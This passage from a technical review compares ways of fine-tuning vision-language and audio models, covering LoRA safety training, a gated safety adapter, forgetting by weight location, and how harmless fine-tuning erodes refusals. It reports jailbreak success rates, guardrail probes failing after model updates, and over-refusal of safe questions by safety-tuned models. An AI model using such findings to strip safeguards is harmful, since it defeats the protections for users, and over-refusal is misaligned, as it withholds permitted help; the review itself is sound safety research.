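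The harmful examples therefore seem to have mattered more under LoRA, but the reason could be the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. LoRA typically needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning, according to the *LoRA primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines. In their later safety training, Zong and colleagues used a rate 20 times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. If the LoRA versions of LLaVA were also trained at a much higher rate, that alone could explain why a few harmful examples affected them more. Testing this would require training with each method at several learning rates.

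LoRA did not do more harm than full fine-tuning in every test. With the original data, Llama Guard rated 83.5% of FigStep's image attacks as successful against the smaller LoRA model, compared with 88.8% against the fully fine-tuned one. In *Safe LoRA* (2024), training the text model Llama-2-Chat on purely harmful examples gave a harmfulness score 0.1 higher with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. That result is compatible with Zong and colleagues' explanation, which concerns rare harmful examples in a large harmless dataset. LoRA's small number of weights is unlikely to cause the extra risk, though, because *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that misalignment increased with LoRA rank.

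### Teaching refusals through LoRA

When the training data teach refusals, LoRA and full fine-tuning give similar results in LLaVA. Zong and colleagues trained the model on VLGuard together with ordinary examples, and both the LoRA and fully fine-tuned 7B versions resisted every FigStep attack. The LoRA version accepted 77.2% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 80.8% for full fine-tuning. At 13B, the LoRA version accepted more of them, 83.2% compared with 77.2%.

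Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found larger differences in text-only models. They trained each model on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, and also tried full fine-tuning with 12,000 ordinary examples added. The table shows the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks and scores on general knowledge and mathematics, all in per cent.

| Model | Training | Successful attacks | Knowledge | Mathematics |
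|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | Full, with ordinary data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | Full, with ordinary data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

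Mou and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped nearly every attack, but Llama's knowledge score fell sharply and the tuned models often refused harmless instructions. Adding ordinary examples to the training data repaired most of the damage but also let many of the attacks succeed again. LoRA achieved most of the safety gain with little loss, although Mistral-7B's knowledge score fell from 56.8% to 53.4%.

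This comparison doesn't include a test like XSTest, so it could miss refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. LoRA doesn't reliably prevent such refusals. Zong and colleagues say they used LoRA to train a LLaVA model on VLGuard alone, and that model refused more than half of XSTest's safe questions.

LoRA was less effective with preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In Mou and colleagues' experiment, 29.4% of attacks on Qwen still succeeded after preference training with LoRA, compared with 16.0% after full fine-tuning on the same kind of data. *SPA-VL* (2024) reports that LoRA preference training reduced LLaVA-7B's unsafe answers on one benchmark from 44.2% to 14.0%, but its main experiments produced larger gains. For reinforcement learning, however, Thinking Machines reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning even at low ranks.

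One explanation for why LoRA does less harm to a model's other abilities is that learning to refuse takes only a small change to the weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three text-only reasoning models on refusals. LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning scores close to the original. Rank-1 LoRA was enough, whereas full fine-tuning changed the weights along dozens of directions in most layers.

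They also analysed a simplified linear model. If a new task needs a change of rank r₀ and the adapter has rank r ≥ r₀, the loss on the original task is at most about

C × (r − r₀) ÷ D

C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and D measures how many directions the original ability is spread across. Spare rank therefore does little harm to a broad ability but can damage a narrow one. The proof assumes that the two tasks depend on separate directions in the input, which may not be true of real tasks. Still, its conclusion is consistent with a result on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training, where LoRA gave no useful advantage. Neither this study nor the one by Mou and colleagues tested models with images.

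### Adapter types and hallucination

LoRA is one of several methods that train a small number of weights. Zhou, He and colleagues (2024) compared four of them in *An Empirical Study on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for MultiModal Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about abstract diagrams and then tested it on ordinary photos. They selected 100 examples on which the original model did not hallucinate, and counted how many produced a hallucination after fine-tuning.

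| Method | What training adds | After 3 passes | After 12 passes | Average of four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck adapter | Small networks inside each layer | 17 | 10 | 13.3 |
| IA3 | Vectors that rescale activations | 14 | 16 | 16.0 |
| LoRA | The matrices B and A | 15 | 20 | 16.8 |
| Prefix-tuning | Trained vectors placed before the input | 24 | 31 | 25.0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that bottleneck adapters may help address hallucination. The evidence is weak because LoRA was slightly ahead after three passes, and the two differed clearly only after longer training. The ranking also changed on MMHAL-Bench, another hallucination test. After the same diagram training, prefix-tuning and the bottleneck adapter tied for the lowest hallucination rate, 70%, while LoRA and IA3 had 83%. After training on photo captions instead, all four had rates between 81% and 84%.

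This experiment measured how much hallucination ordinary fine-tuning introduced, not how well each method could correct it. It also didn't include a fully fine-tuned model, and the learning rate for LoRA was four times that for the bottleneck adapter. A developer who wants to reduce hallucination should probably choose the training examples before the type of adapter.

### Separate adapters for images and text

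Ordinary LoRA applies the same added matrices to image and text tokens. *MokA* (2025) criticises this design for overlooking the differences between the two kinds of token. In *MaLoRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave each kind its own adapter, hoping to make the model rely more on the image.

Their method changes the keys in the language model's attention. When the model processes token i, its attention to token j depends on the score

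qᵢ·kⱼ ÷ √d

where q is a vector called the query, k is the key and d is their length. Text-only pretraining shaped most of the queries, so Zheng and colleagues suspected that they match text keys better than image keys. In LLaVA's first layer, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions was about 0.94 for image keys against text keys, and at most 0.02 within either group.

For a token with activation h, MaLoRA computes the key as

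k = W_k·h + α·[g·Δ_image(h) + (1 − g)·Δ_text(h)]

The two Δ terms are the outputs of separate LoRA adapters. A small network predicts g, which is close to 1 for image tokens and close to 0 for text. Training also pulls the two distributions of keys together and limits how far the image keys move relative to each other.

With Qwen3-VL-8B, MaLoRA reached 75.0% accuracy on MMStar, a general test of visual reasoning, compared with 70.3% for ordinary LoRA. On DynaMath, which tests visual mathematics, it reached 41.4%, compared with 36.2%. The gains for LLaVA were smaller, at less than a point on MMStar and about two points on DynaMath.

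In one comparison, most of the improvement came from separating the adapters rather than aligning the keys. On WeMath, another mathematics test, LLaVA scored 35.0% with ordinary LoRA, 36.78% with separate adapters and the trained gate, and 36.84% with the full method, which adds key alignment. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.1%, 69.9% and 70.8%, so alignment helped it somewhat more.

The main results do not include a hallucination benchmark, so it is uncertain whether MaLoRA would stop a model from inventing objects. Developers can merge ordinary LoRA adapters into W_k, but not MaLoRA's, because g varies from token to token. Keeping them separate added 31% to the response time for answers of 20 tokens, compared with less than 1% for merged LoRA, although the relative slowdown should shrink in longer answers.

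### Switching on a safety adapter only when needed

A merged safety adapter affects every answer, including those that were already safe. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, instead kept the adapter separate and added a gate that opens when an answer seems about to become harmful. For token t, the weights are

Wₜ = W₀ + gₜ·(α/r)·B·A

where gₜ is 0 or 1. When it is 0, the model is exactly the original. The process for each token is:

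1. The model computes the probabilities for the next token, with the adapter on or off as the previous step determined.
2. A small classifier reads the final layer's activation and estimates the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe.
3. If the estimate is above 0.8, the adapter switches on from the following token and stays on for eight tokens. Each new estimate above 0.8 restarts the count.
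4. If the count runs out, the adapter switches off and the original model continues the answer.

In one example, the user asks how nuclear weapons are manufactured and supplies a picture of an explosion. The model starts with a harmless description of the picture, then begins to move towards giving instructions. The gate opens, and the adapter steers the answer to a refusal.

To train the system, Ma and colleagues took harmful answers from the SPA-VL dataset and cut each one just before the first clearly risky token. They added a short transition, such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. They trained the classifier to recognise the cutting point and the adapter to generate the transition and continuation. For Qwen3.5-9B, the classifier has 8,194 weights and the adapter, which sits in the middle five layers, has about 6 million.

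The next table compares the original models, SafeRI, and SafeRI's adapter kept always on. Safety is the average of five benchmarks, including XSTest, which penalises both refusing safe questions and answering unsafe ones. General ability is the average of three image benchmarks. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Model | Version | Safety | XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
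| Qwen3.5-9B | Original | 86.6 | 90.5 | 67.9 |
| | SafeRI | 88.9 | 90.5 | 67.6 |
| | Always on | 89.4 | 81.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Original | 86.5 | 87.8 | 61.1 |
| | SafeRI | 87.7 | 89.5 | 62.2 |
| | Always on | 84.7 | 69.3 | 44.8 |
| Llama3.2-Vision-11B | Original | 83.5 | 89.6 | 59.5 |
| | SafeRI | 84.3 | 85.5 | 58.9 |
| | Always on | 85.6 | 81.1 | 54.8 |

SafeRI improved safety by one to two points while keeping general ability close to the original. The improvement is small partly because the original models already refused most harmful requests. On AdvBench, the original Qwen3.5-9B gave a safe response 99.6% of the time.

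The comparison probably understates how well an always-on adapter can perform. Ma and colleagues trained the adapter only to redirect answers that were becoming unsafe, so leaving it on during ordinary questions uses it in situations its training didn't cover. A fairer comparison would use an always-on adapter trained with many ordinary examples, as in Zong and colleagues' recipe.

The always-on adapter was also better than SafeRI at cases where only the combination of image and question is dangerous. On MSSBench, Qwen3.5-9B scored 52.3 originally, 56.9 with SafeRI and 66.1 with the adapter always on. A model that cannot tell safe from unsafe situations would score 50. The classifier may have too little to detect in these cases, because dangerous advice, such as serving a dish to someone who is allergic to it, can consist entirely of harmless words.

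### What happens when the detector is wrong

If the classifier misses a harmful answer, the adapter stays off and the user gets whatever the original model would have written. Ma and colleagues tested the classifier on pairs of safe and unsafe partial answers to the same XSTest questions, and it caught 92% of the unsafe ones. SafeRI made little difference against PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a request. About 24% to 25% of attempts succeeded within ten tries with or without it.

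A false alarm activates an adapter that has learned to interrupt the answer, even though the answer is safe. In the test with paired answers, 88.5% of the classifier's warnings were correct. Half of the answers were safe, so it must have flagged about 12% of those. On two safety benchmarks, 4% to 8% of the gate's first activations were false alarms. Most requests in those benchmarks were risky, so the proportion would presumably be higher in everyday use.

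The general benchmarks also suggest that the gate opens on ordinary questions. Ma and colleagues always selected the most probable token, so a model whose gate never opened should have scored the same as the original. Instead, Qwen3.5-2B's score rose from 64.4 to 73.4 on MMBench and fell from 70.8 to 66.1 on MM-Vet. Neither change is visible in the table's average, which stayed nearly the same.

A correct warning can also come too late, because the classifier's estimate affects only the next token and the system cannot take back words the user has already seen. Lowering the threshold catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms. On a mix of safety and general benchmarks, a threshold of 0.5 reduced the 9B model's average score by 0.5 points, while thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 raised it by 1.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. Ma and colleagues chose 0.8 using benchmarks that also appear in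 their main results, so performance on new requests could be somewhat worse.

*CLEAR* (2026), a text-only system, avoids the delay by estimating the risk from the prompt before the answer begins. It uses this estimate to scale the safety adapter's contribution instead of switching it on or off. The adapter can then influence the first token, but the system cannot react if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer.

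Both designs depend on a detector that reads the model's activations, which can shift whenever a developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept similar detectors fixed while updating the model through LoRA. Safety training increased the detectors' errors five to seven times as much as general training did, possibly because it made harmless prompts look more like harmful ones to the detector. After further safety training, a developer would therefore need to retest the detector and perhaps retrain it or choose a new threshold.

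## Which location costs the least general ability?

Training only the language model's attention weights barely reduces general ability, and training two of its three feed-forward matrices reduces it a little. Training the vision encoder or the whole language model reduces it much more. Training the projector also reduces it little, but in the most direct comparison available, the model learned very little from it.

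That comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues, who taught models new skills rather than repairing faults, so applying their results to safety or grounding corrections is an inference. The results may also depend on the learning rate, which they did not vary systematically.

### Five skills in a row

Zhu and colleagues trained one part of LLaVA-OneVision on five skills in turn: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in images and reading clocks. They made a single pass through the data for each skill and included no examples from earlier skills. After each stage, they tested the model on all five skills and eight general benchmarks.

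Let Aₖ(j) be the accuracy on skill k after stage j, with stage 0 as the original model. Then

learning = average of Aₖ(k) − Aₖ(0) over all five skills

loss of earlier skills = average of Aₖ(5) − Aₖ(k) over the first four skills

The table gives both in percentage points, along with held-out forgetting on the general benchmarks, averaged over three orderings of the skills. The original model scored 43.9 on the five skills.

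| Part trained | Learning | Loss of earlier skills | Held-out forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | +29.9 | −25.9 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −12.7 | −10.8 |
| Projector | +2.3 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Language model | +31.8 | −23.5 | −23.3 |
| Attention, all four matrices | +24.9 | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| Attention without its output matrix | +14.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Feed-forward, all three matrices | +31.1 | −19.5 | −15.7 |
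| Feed-forward, gate and up matrices | +30.5 | −4.2 | −2.1 |

Training the whole language model produced the most learning on average, but most of it was lost by the end. The net gain on the five skills was 31.8 − 0.8 × 23.5 = 13.0 points. The forgetting term is multiplied by 0.8 because only the first four of the five skills had time to be forgotten. Training only the gate and up matrices gave a net gain of 27.1 points.

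The encoder was the worst place to train because the model lost more general ability than it gained in new skills. In one training order, training the encoder on birds cut counting accuracy from 52.4% to 22.1%, while training the language model on the same birds slightly improved it. The encoder supplies the features for every image, so a change that helps the model recognise birds can easily harm its performance on other tasks.

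Training the projector reduced general ability only slightly, but the model also learned little from it. The model lost 0.57 points of general ability for each point it learned through the projector, compared with 0.02 through attention. However, the general benchmarks test vision-language ability, so this comparison leaves out an advantage of training the encoder or projector, which is that it cannot affect text-only answers. Iskandar and colleagues found this advantage to be considerable.

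The losses depend heavily on the order of the skills. The full model lost 10.9 points in the default order, so it must have lost about 36 on average in the other two. One of those ended with counting, the most damaging skill for most versions. Losses were also much smaller after training on a single skill, which is closer to what a developer does when making one correction. The average loss was then 2.8 points with the language model and 4.2 with the encoder, with no measurable loss with attention.

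### Results for two other models

Zhu and colleagues repeated the default order with LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL, this time training the encoder and projector together. Each cell lists learning first and held-out forgetting second.

| Part trained | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | +31.7 / −32.0 | +17.3 / −17.5 |
| Encoder and projector | +0.1 / −13.4 | +12.1 / −6.2 |
| Language model | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
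| Attention | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
| Feed-forward, all three matrices | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| Feed-forward, gate and up matrices | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

Training attention again reduced general ability less than training any other part of the language model, but the drop on LLaVA-NeXT was still 7.7 points, so the near-zero drop in the other two models is not a general rule. Training the gate and up matrices was also less attractive on LLaVA-NeXT, because it reduced general ability slightly more than training attention did and the model learned about the same amount.

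Results from training the encoder and projector vary too much to support a firm conclusion. On LLaVA-NeXT, training them on birds reduced bird accuracy from 32.6% to 4.2%, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair test of the location. On Qwen2.5-VL, training them produced a gain of 12.1 points, nearly all from clocks (8.2% to 57.5%) and birds (81.4% to 92.3%).

### Why attention and feed-forward weights differ

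Attention and feed-forward networks both add to the sum that determines the next word. Attention mostly moves information between positions, while the feed-forward network, often called an MLP, computes

MLP(x) = W_down · [φ(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x)]

where φ is a fixed function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices detect features in x, such as signs that the text is about a bird. The down matrix then turns the detected features into an addition to the sum, which raises the probability of some words and lowers that of others.

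Zhu and colleagues suspected that much of the forgetting is a bias towards the words that appear in the training answers. Before running the experiment, they predicted that training the gate and up matrices while freezing the down matrix would therefore preserve general ability. When they tested this, held-out forgetting fell from 15.7 points to 2.1, with almost no loss of learning. Having fewer trainable weights probably doesn't explain the drop, because the gate and up matrices contain two thirds of the feed-forward weights.

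The division of roles is not strict, since attention also adds to the sum through its output matrix. Freezing this matrix reduced learning by 10 points and held-out forgetting by only 0.8, so most of what attention adds seems useful.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much each layer's contribution to the word scores changed, and found the largest changes in the feed-forward networks of the last four or five layers. Training only the first 23 of the 28 layers taught the skills about as well as training all of them, with much less forgetting, which fits the explanation. But training only the last five layers also caused little forgetting, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to how little those layers learned. Changes to the late layers may therefore cause forgetting mainly when earlier layers change too.

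Text-only experiments give partly similar results. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) fine-tuned three small language models on instructions while freezing one group of weights at a time. With English instructions, freezing the feed-forward networks prevented 28% to 45% of the forgetting, and freezing attention prevented 7% to 17%. With Korean instructions, freezing attention prevented 43% of the forgetting in one model, while freezing the feed-forward networks prevented 8%. Which weights cause the forgetting seems to depend on both the training data and the architecture.

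The same study explains why narrow data would bias a model's output in the first place. At each step, training pushes the score of word t in proportion to

1[t = y] − pₜ

where y is the correct next word, pₜ is the probability the model gives to t, and 1[t = y] is 1 if t is the correct word and 0 otherwise. A word that never appears in the training answers is never the correct one, so its score only gets pushed down. Han, Song and Park studied how this changes the output embeddings, the final weights that produce the word scores. Zhu and colleagues kept those weights frozen when they trained separate parts, but the same pressure reaches the layers before them.

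### Numbers where they don't belong

Counting is a good test of this idea because the answers are so uniform. Zhu and colleagues asked models to caption 100 images after different amounts of training on counting. At each word, they recorded the probability of the most likely number word from a list of 38:

B = average over captions and positions of max p(v | image, caption so far), for v in the list

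Training the whole language model or all the feed-forward matrices raised B sharply, while training attention left it near its original level. Across methods and stages of training, a higher B went with lower general scores (a rank correlation of −0.84). After its feed-forward networks were trained, the model captioned one image "There are 2 photos in the photo." It still recognised what was in most images, but described them as if someone had asked for a count.

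Such a correlation could arise because number bias and other damage both grow with training. The recovery of lost abilities is stronger evidence. The next table shows the average general score after each stage, in the default order.

| Model and part trained | Original | Birds | Counting | Medical | Text | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, language model | 76.4 | 76.3 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 66.9 |
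| LLaVA-OneVision, attention | 76.4 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 76.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, feed-forward | 77.9 | 74.3 | 7.4 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, attention | 77.9 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 78.5 |

After feed-forward training on counting, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.1% on AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams. That is far below chance, so the model can hardly have been choosing among the options. After further training on medical questions, which have more varied answers, it scored 81.0%, close to its original 82.9%. A single pass through the medical data could not have retaught it to read diagrams, so it had kept that ability but stopped giving answers in a usable form after the counting training. In LLaVA-OneVision, number bias also fell during the medical stage as the general scores recovered.

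Recovery was usually incomplete, and clock training lowered the scores again. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each new skill brings its own bias, though they measured only the bias towards numbers. Some of the remaining loss could be real damage to the model's abilities.

### LoRA, distillation and weight averaging

A developer can also limit forgetting without changing the location. Zhu and colleagues tried four such methods on the feed-forward networks of LLaVA-OneVision: LoRA, distillation, weight averaging and a mixture of experts.

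Distillation trains the original weights but adds a penalty whenever the predictions drift away from those of a frozen copy from the previous stage:

L = L_task + KL(previous model ‖ current model)

KL measures the difference between two sets of word probabilities. Weight averaging takes place after ordinary training and mixes the trained weights with the original ones:

θ = 0.7·θ_original + 0.3·θ_trained

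The mixture of experts keeps each original feed-forward network frozen, trains a copy beside it, and learns how to weight the two for each input.

The table shows the change from the original model after all five skills, in the default order only.

| Method | Five skills | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed-forward training | +28.1 | −3.6 |
| LoRA | +16.9 | −4.2 |
| Distillation | +27.1 | −0.5 |
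| Weight averaging | +26.4 | −0.5 |
| Mixture of experts | +25.9 | −1.0 |
| Gate and up matrices only | +29.5 | −0.2 |
| Attention only | +22.7 | +0.1 |

Distillation and weight averaging preserved general ability nearly as well as the selective methods. The distillation result also supports the output-bias explanation, because distillation directly penalises changes in output and prevented most of the forgetting without freezing any matrix. However, it needs a second copy of the model and processed 0.81 examples per second, compared with 1.46 for attention-only training. The mixture of experts lost slightly more general ability and processed 0.44 examples per second. For weight averaging, Zhu and colleagues tried five mixtures and reported the one with the best trade-off, so a developer would also need to search for a suitable one.

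LoRA did worst on both measures, which is surprising given the text-only evidence that it forgets less than full fine-tuning. The most likely problem is the learning rate. LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, and Zhu and colleagues mention no separate rate for it. The LoRA model reached only 33.7% on clocks, compared with 74.0% for ordinary training, so it may have learned too slowly, though that would not explain why it also forgot more.

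### How much depends on the learning rate

Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rate for every part of LLaVA-OneVision's language model, and a lower one for the encoder and projector. Training a part might cause severe forgetting at one rate but much less at another.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show how large this effect can be in text-only models. They varied the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step) while teaching a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to use software tools. The setting with the lower rate and smaller batches scored only 1.03 points lower on the new skill but kept 9.27 points more of the model's general ability. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also finds that low rates tend to preserve the original model's features.

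Some of the loss in general ability from training the whole language model could therefore come from an unsuitable learning rate. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-VL, whose rate was four times the one used for LLaVA-OneVision's language model. Training any part of Qwen2.5-VL's language model to count lowered its counting accuracy from 58.6% to between 47.0% and 53.4%. A lower rate might have avoided both this drop and the collapse in general scores.

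To compare locations fairly, a developer would tune the rate for each one separately. Joshi and colleagues choose the setting that maximises

U = gain on the new skill + change in general ability

where the second term is negative if the model forgets. At the rates Zhu and colleagues used, U is 28.4 for the gate and up matrices, 24.3 for attention, 8.5 for the whole language model, 1.0 for the projector and −1.2 for the encoder. The gap between the first two and the rest is wide. Attention and the gate and up matrices are good choices at an ordinary rate, but the experiments do not show that other locations must be costly.

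Whole matrices may also be too coarse a unit for deciding what to freeze. *Model-Dowser* (2026) estimates how important each weight is to a multimodal model's existing abilities and freezes the most important ones during fine-tuning.

### An earlier comparison of the projector and LoRA

Zhai, Tong and colleagues studied this question as early as 2023, in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned the original LLaVA to classify images, training either the projector alone or the projector and LoRA adapters on the language model. The table shows the 7-billion-weight model's percentage accuracy after three passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes.

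| Part trained | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| Projector | 17.1 | 92.2 | 36.2 | 30.8 |
| Projector and LoRA | 2.8 | 94.6 | 3.1 | 17.9 |

Training only the projector taught the model the task almost as well as adding LoRA did. It also improved accuracy on both of the other photo collections, whereas adding LoRA cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 3.1%. Both methods reduced accuracy on handwritten digits. The CIFAR-10 scores probably overstate how much the model learned, because Zhai and colleagues tested on a sample of the training images. *LLaVAFlow* (2026) points out that they also tested only classification, not broader multimodal tasks.

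After Zhai and colleagues trained LLaVA on digits with LoRA, it described a picture of a plane with "The airplane is 8," an early sign of the bias that Zhu and colleagues later measured. GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, marked such answers wrong, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7.0%. When Zhai and colleagues instead matched each answer to the class name closest in meaning, accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 68.1% for the original model, so most of the apparent loss was in the wording of the answers.

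Matching did not fix every case. The LoRA model trained on CIFAR-10 still scored only 6.1% on CIFAR-100, probably because it kept using the ten class names it had learned. On miniImageNet, for example, a LoRA model trained on CIFAR-10 called 98% of Tibetan mastiffs "dog", which is correct but doesn't help someone who asked for the breed.

### Why did the projector learn so little?

Training the projector raised scores by 2.3 points in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but by 6 to 30 points on single skills in Lee and colleagues' work on GLM-5.2. Three differences between the studies could explain the gap.

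The two studies covered different sets of skills. Both included counting, where the gains were similar, at 4.2 points when Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision's projector on that skill alone and 5.8 points for GLM-5.2. Training LLaVA-OneVision's projector also added 5.7 points on birds but almost nothing on medical questions, text or clocks. Training only the language model's attention layers, with the encoder and projector frozen, raised clock accuracy by 56 points, so the projected features already contained the position of the hands and the language model had to learn to use it. Training the projector can help most when the language model already has the skill and lacks only a usable input.

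Earlier training probably matters as well. GLM-5.2's projector had been trained only on single images, and its gains averaged about 19 points on the six multi-image skills and 10 on the three single-image skills. The original LLaVA's projector, a single matrix with little earlier training, also improved a great deal in the 2023 study. LLaVA-OneVision's projector may have had less room to improve. Earlier training cannot be the full explanation, because GLM-5.2's projector had also had two rounds of it and still improved on single-image skills.

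The third difference is in the training settings. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and ten passes through 1,000 examples, while Zhu and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁶ and one pass through larger datasets. With the usual optimisers, the learning rate roughly limits how far a weight can move in one step, so one step could move a weight in GLM-5.2's projector as far as 50 steps could in LLaVA-OneVision's. Neither study varied the rate to test its effect. Retraining LLaVA-OneVision's projector on the same five skills at 10⁻⁴ would be informative and take little compute. Until someone does this, the +2.3 is a poor estimate of what a projector can learn.

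### From new skills to corrections

Safety training risks output bias because refusals are often as uniform as answers to counting questions. This bias might contribute to over-refusal, in which case training only attention or the gate and up matrices might reduce it, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this. Safety training is also meant to change what the model writes, so limiting changes in output could weaken the correction as well as its side effects.

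Grounding corrections are perhaps a closer match, since many aim to make the model use image information it already has. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) repaired the comparison of two images by training adapters on the queries and keys of selected attention heads, which determine what those heads attend to. Spreading an adapter of the same size across all layers gave higher accuracy, by 8.0 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 12.3 in InternVL3.5-8B. Restricting a correction to attention can therefore make the repair less effective. Similarly, LLaVA-OneVision gained about seven points less from training only attention than from training the whole language model.

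Zhu and colleagues' eight general benchmarks do not measure refusals or invented objects in long captions. A developer who corrected a model with attention-only training would need to test both, because a model can keep its scores on charts and diagrams while becoming less safe.

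## Which corrections survive later fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can undo a correction without changing the corrected weights. Refusals are especially easy to lose, because they depend on the language model, which later fine-tuning usually updates. In one audio model, training on harmless trivia questions raised the success rate of harmful requests from 5% to 87%.

No published experiment seems to have corrected hallucination or refusals in different parts of the same model and then given every version the same further training. The closest comparisons come from unlearning studies that test how quickly a model relearns what it had forgotten. In those tests, the method of correction mattered at least as much as where it was applied.

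### Three ways to undo a correction

Later fine-tuning can overwrite the corrected weights. It can also change parts of the model that supply their input or use their output.

An example shows why a correction can fail while its own weights stay the same. Suppose a feature f measures the evidence that the dark object in the frisbee photo is a bag. The language model multiplies f by a weight w and writes "bag" if the result exceeds 0.5 and "dog" otherwise.

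| Stage | w | f | w × f | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | dog |
| Developer repairs the encoder | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | bag |
| Later training changes the language model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | dog |

The encoder still supplies the better feature, but the language model now gives it too little weight. Later training can also undo a repair in the language model by weakening the feature. If the developer instead raises w to 1.5 and leaves f at 0.4, the product is 0.6 and the answer is right. If later training then lowers f to 0.3, the product falls to 0.45 and the error returns.

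A repair with a larger margin tolerates more change. If the repaired product is m, the repair fails once later training multiplies the other factor by less than 0.5/m. The encoder repair (m = 0.9) survives until w falls below 56% of its original value, while the language-model repair (m = 0.6) fails once f falls below 83%. A larger margin has a drawback, since a model that needs very little evidence to write "bag" will also write it when there is no bag.

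A downstream failure is easier to fix than an overwritten repair. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.56 would restore the right answer, because f is still 0.9. If later training had returned f to 0.4, the developer would have to repeat the whole repair.

Earlier experiments show both overwriting and upstream change. Updating a hardened encoder during instruction tuning removed some of its resistance to altered images. LLaVA became more likely to answer harmful questions when its features came from a different encoder layer, although no weights had changed.

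Whether later fine-tuning can overwrite a correction depends on which components the training updates. LLaVA's usual recipe freezes the encoder, so the weights of a repaired encoder don't change, although changes to the projector or language model can still alter the repair's effect. The same training can overwrite a repair to either of those components.

### Harmless training can remove refusals

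Audio language models are built much like image models, with an audio encoder in place of the vision encoder. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three of them on harmless spoken questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed. They froze the encoders and trained only the language models, through LoRA, so any change in behaviour had to come from the language models.

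They selected training questions by their similarity to harmful requests. One measure compared the words and another compared the sound, such as the speaker's voice and pitch. A third used Whisper, a speech-recognition encoder that captures both. The table gives the percentage of 520 spoken harmful requests that succeeded before and after training on a quarter of the questions.

| Model | Before | Random quarter | Most similar words | Most similar sound | Most similar in Whisper |
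|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 87.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 2.9 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 23.5 | 30.1 |

The riskiest data differed between models. Questions with similar words reduced Kimi-Audio's safety the most. Questions with similar sound were worse for Qwen2.5-Omni but made Audio Flamingo 3 slightly safer. Roh and colleagues attribute this to what each model's encoder and projector pass on. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output in a two-layer projector, which may discard details of the voice, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni passes the output on unmodified.

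The results are too erratic to support a precise account of each design. Kimi-Audio's rate was 87.1% after training on the closest quarter but 27.5% after training on the closest half. Adding café noise to the closest quarter reduced the rate to 1.0%. The models' training settings also differed, and Kimi-Audio's learning rate was ten times that of Audio Flamingo 3, so the sizes of their losses are not comparable. Still, it seems clear that a developer cannot judge the risk by reading the training questions, since the most damaging ones looked innocent.

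Most of the loss was specific to safety. Fine-tuning lowered Kimi-Audio's score on a spoken reasoning test only from 63.7% to 58.4%, but it raised the success rate of harmful requests to 65.6%.

### Does the model still recognise the harm?

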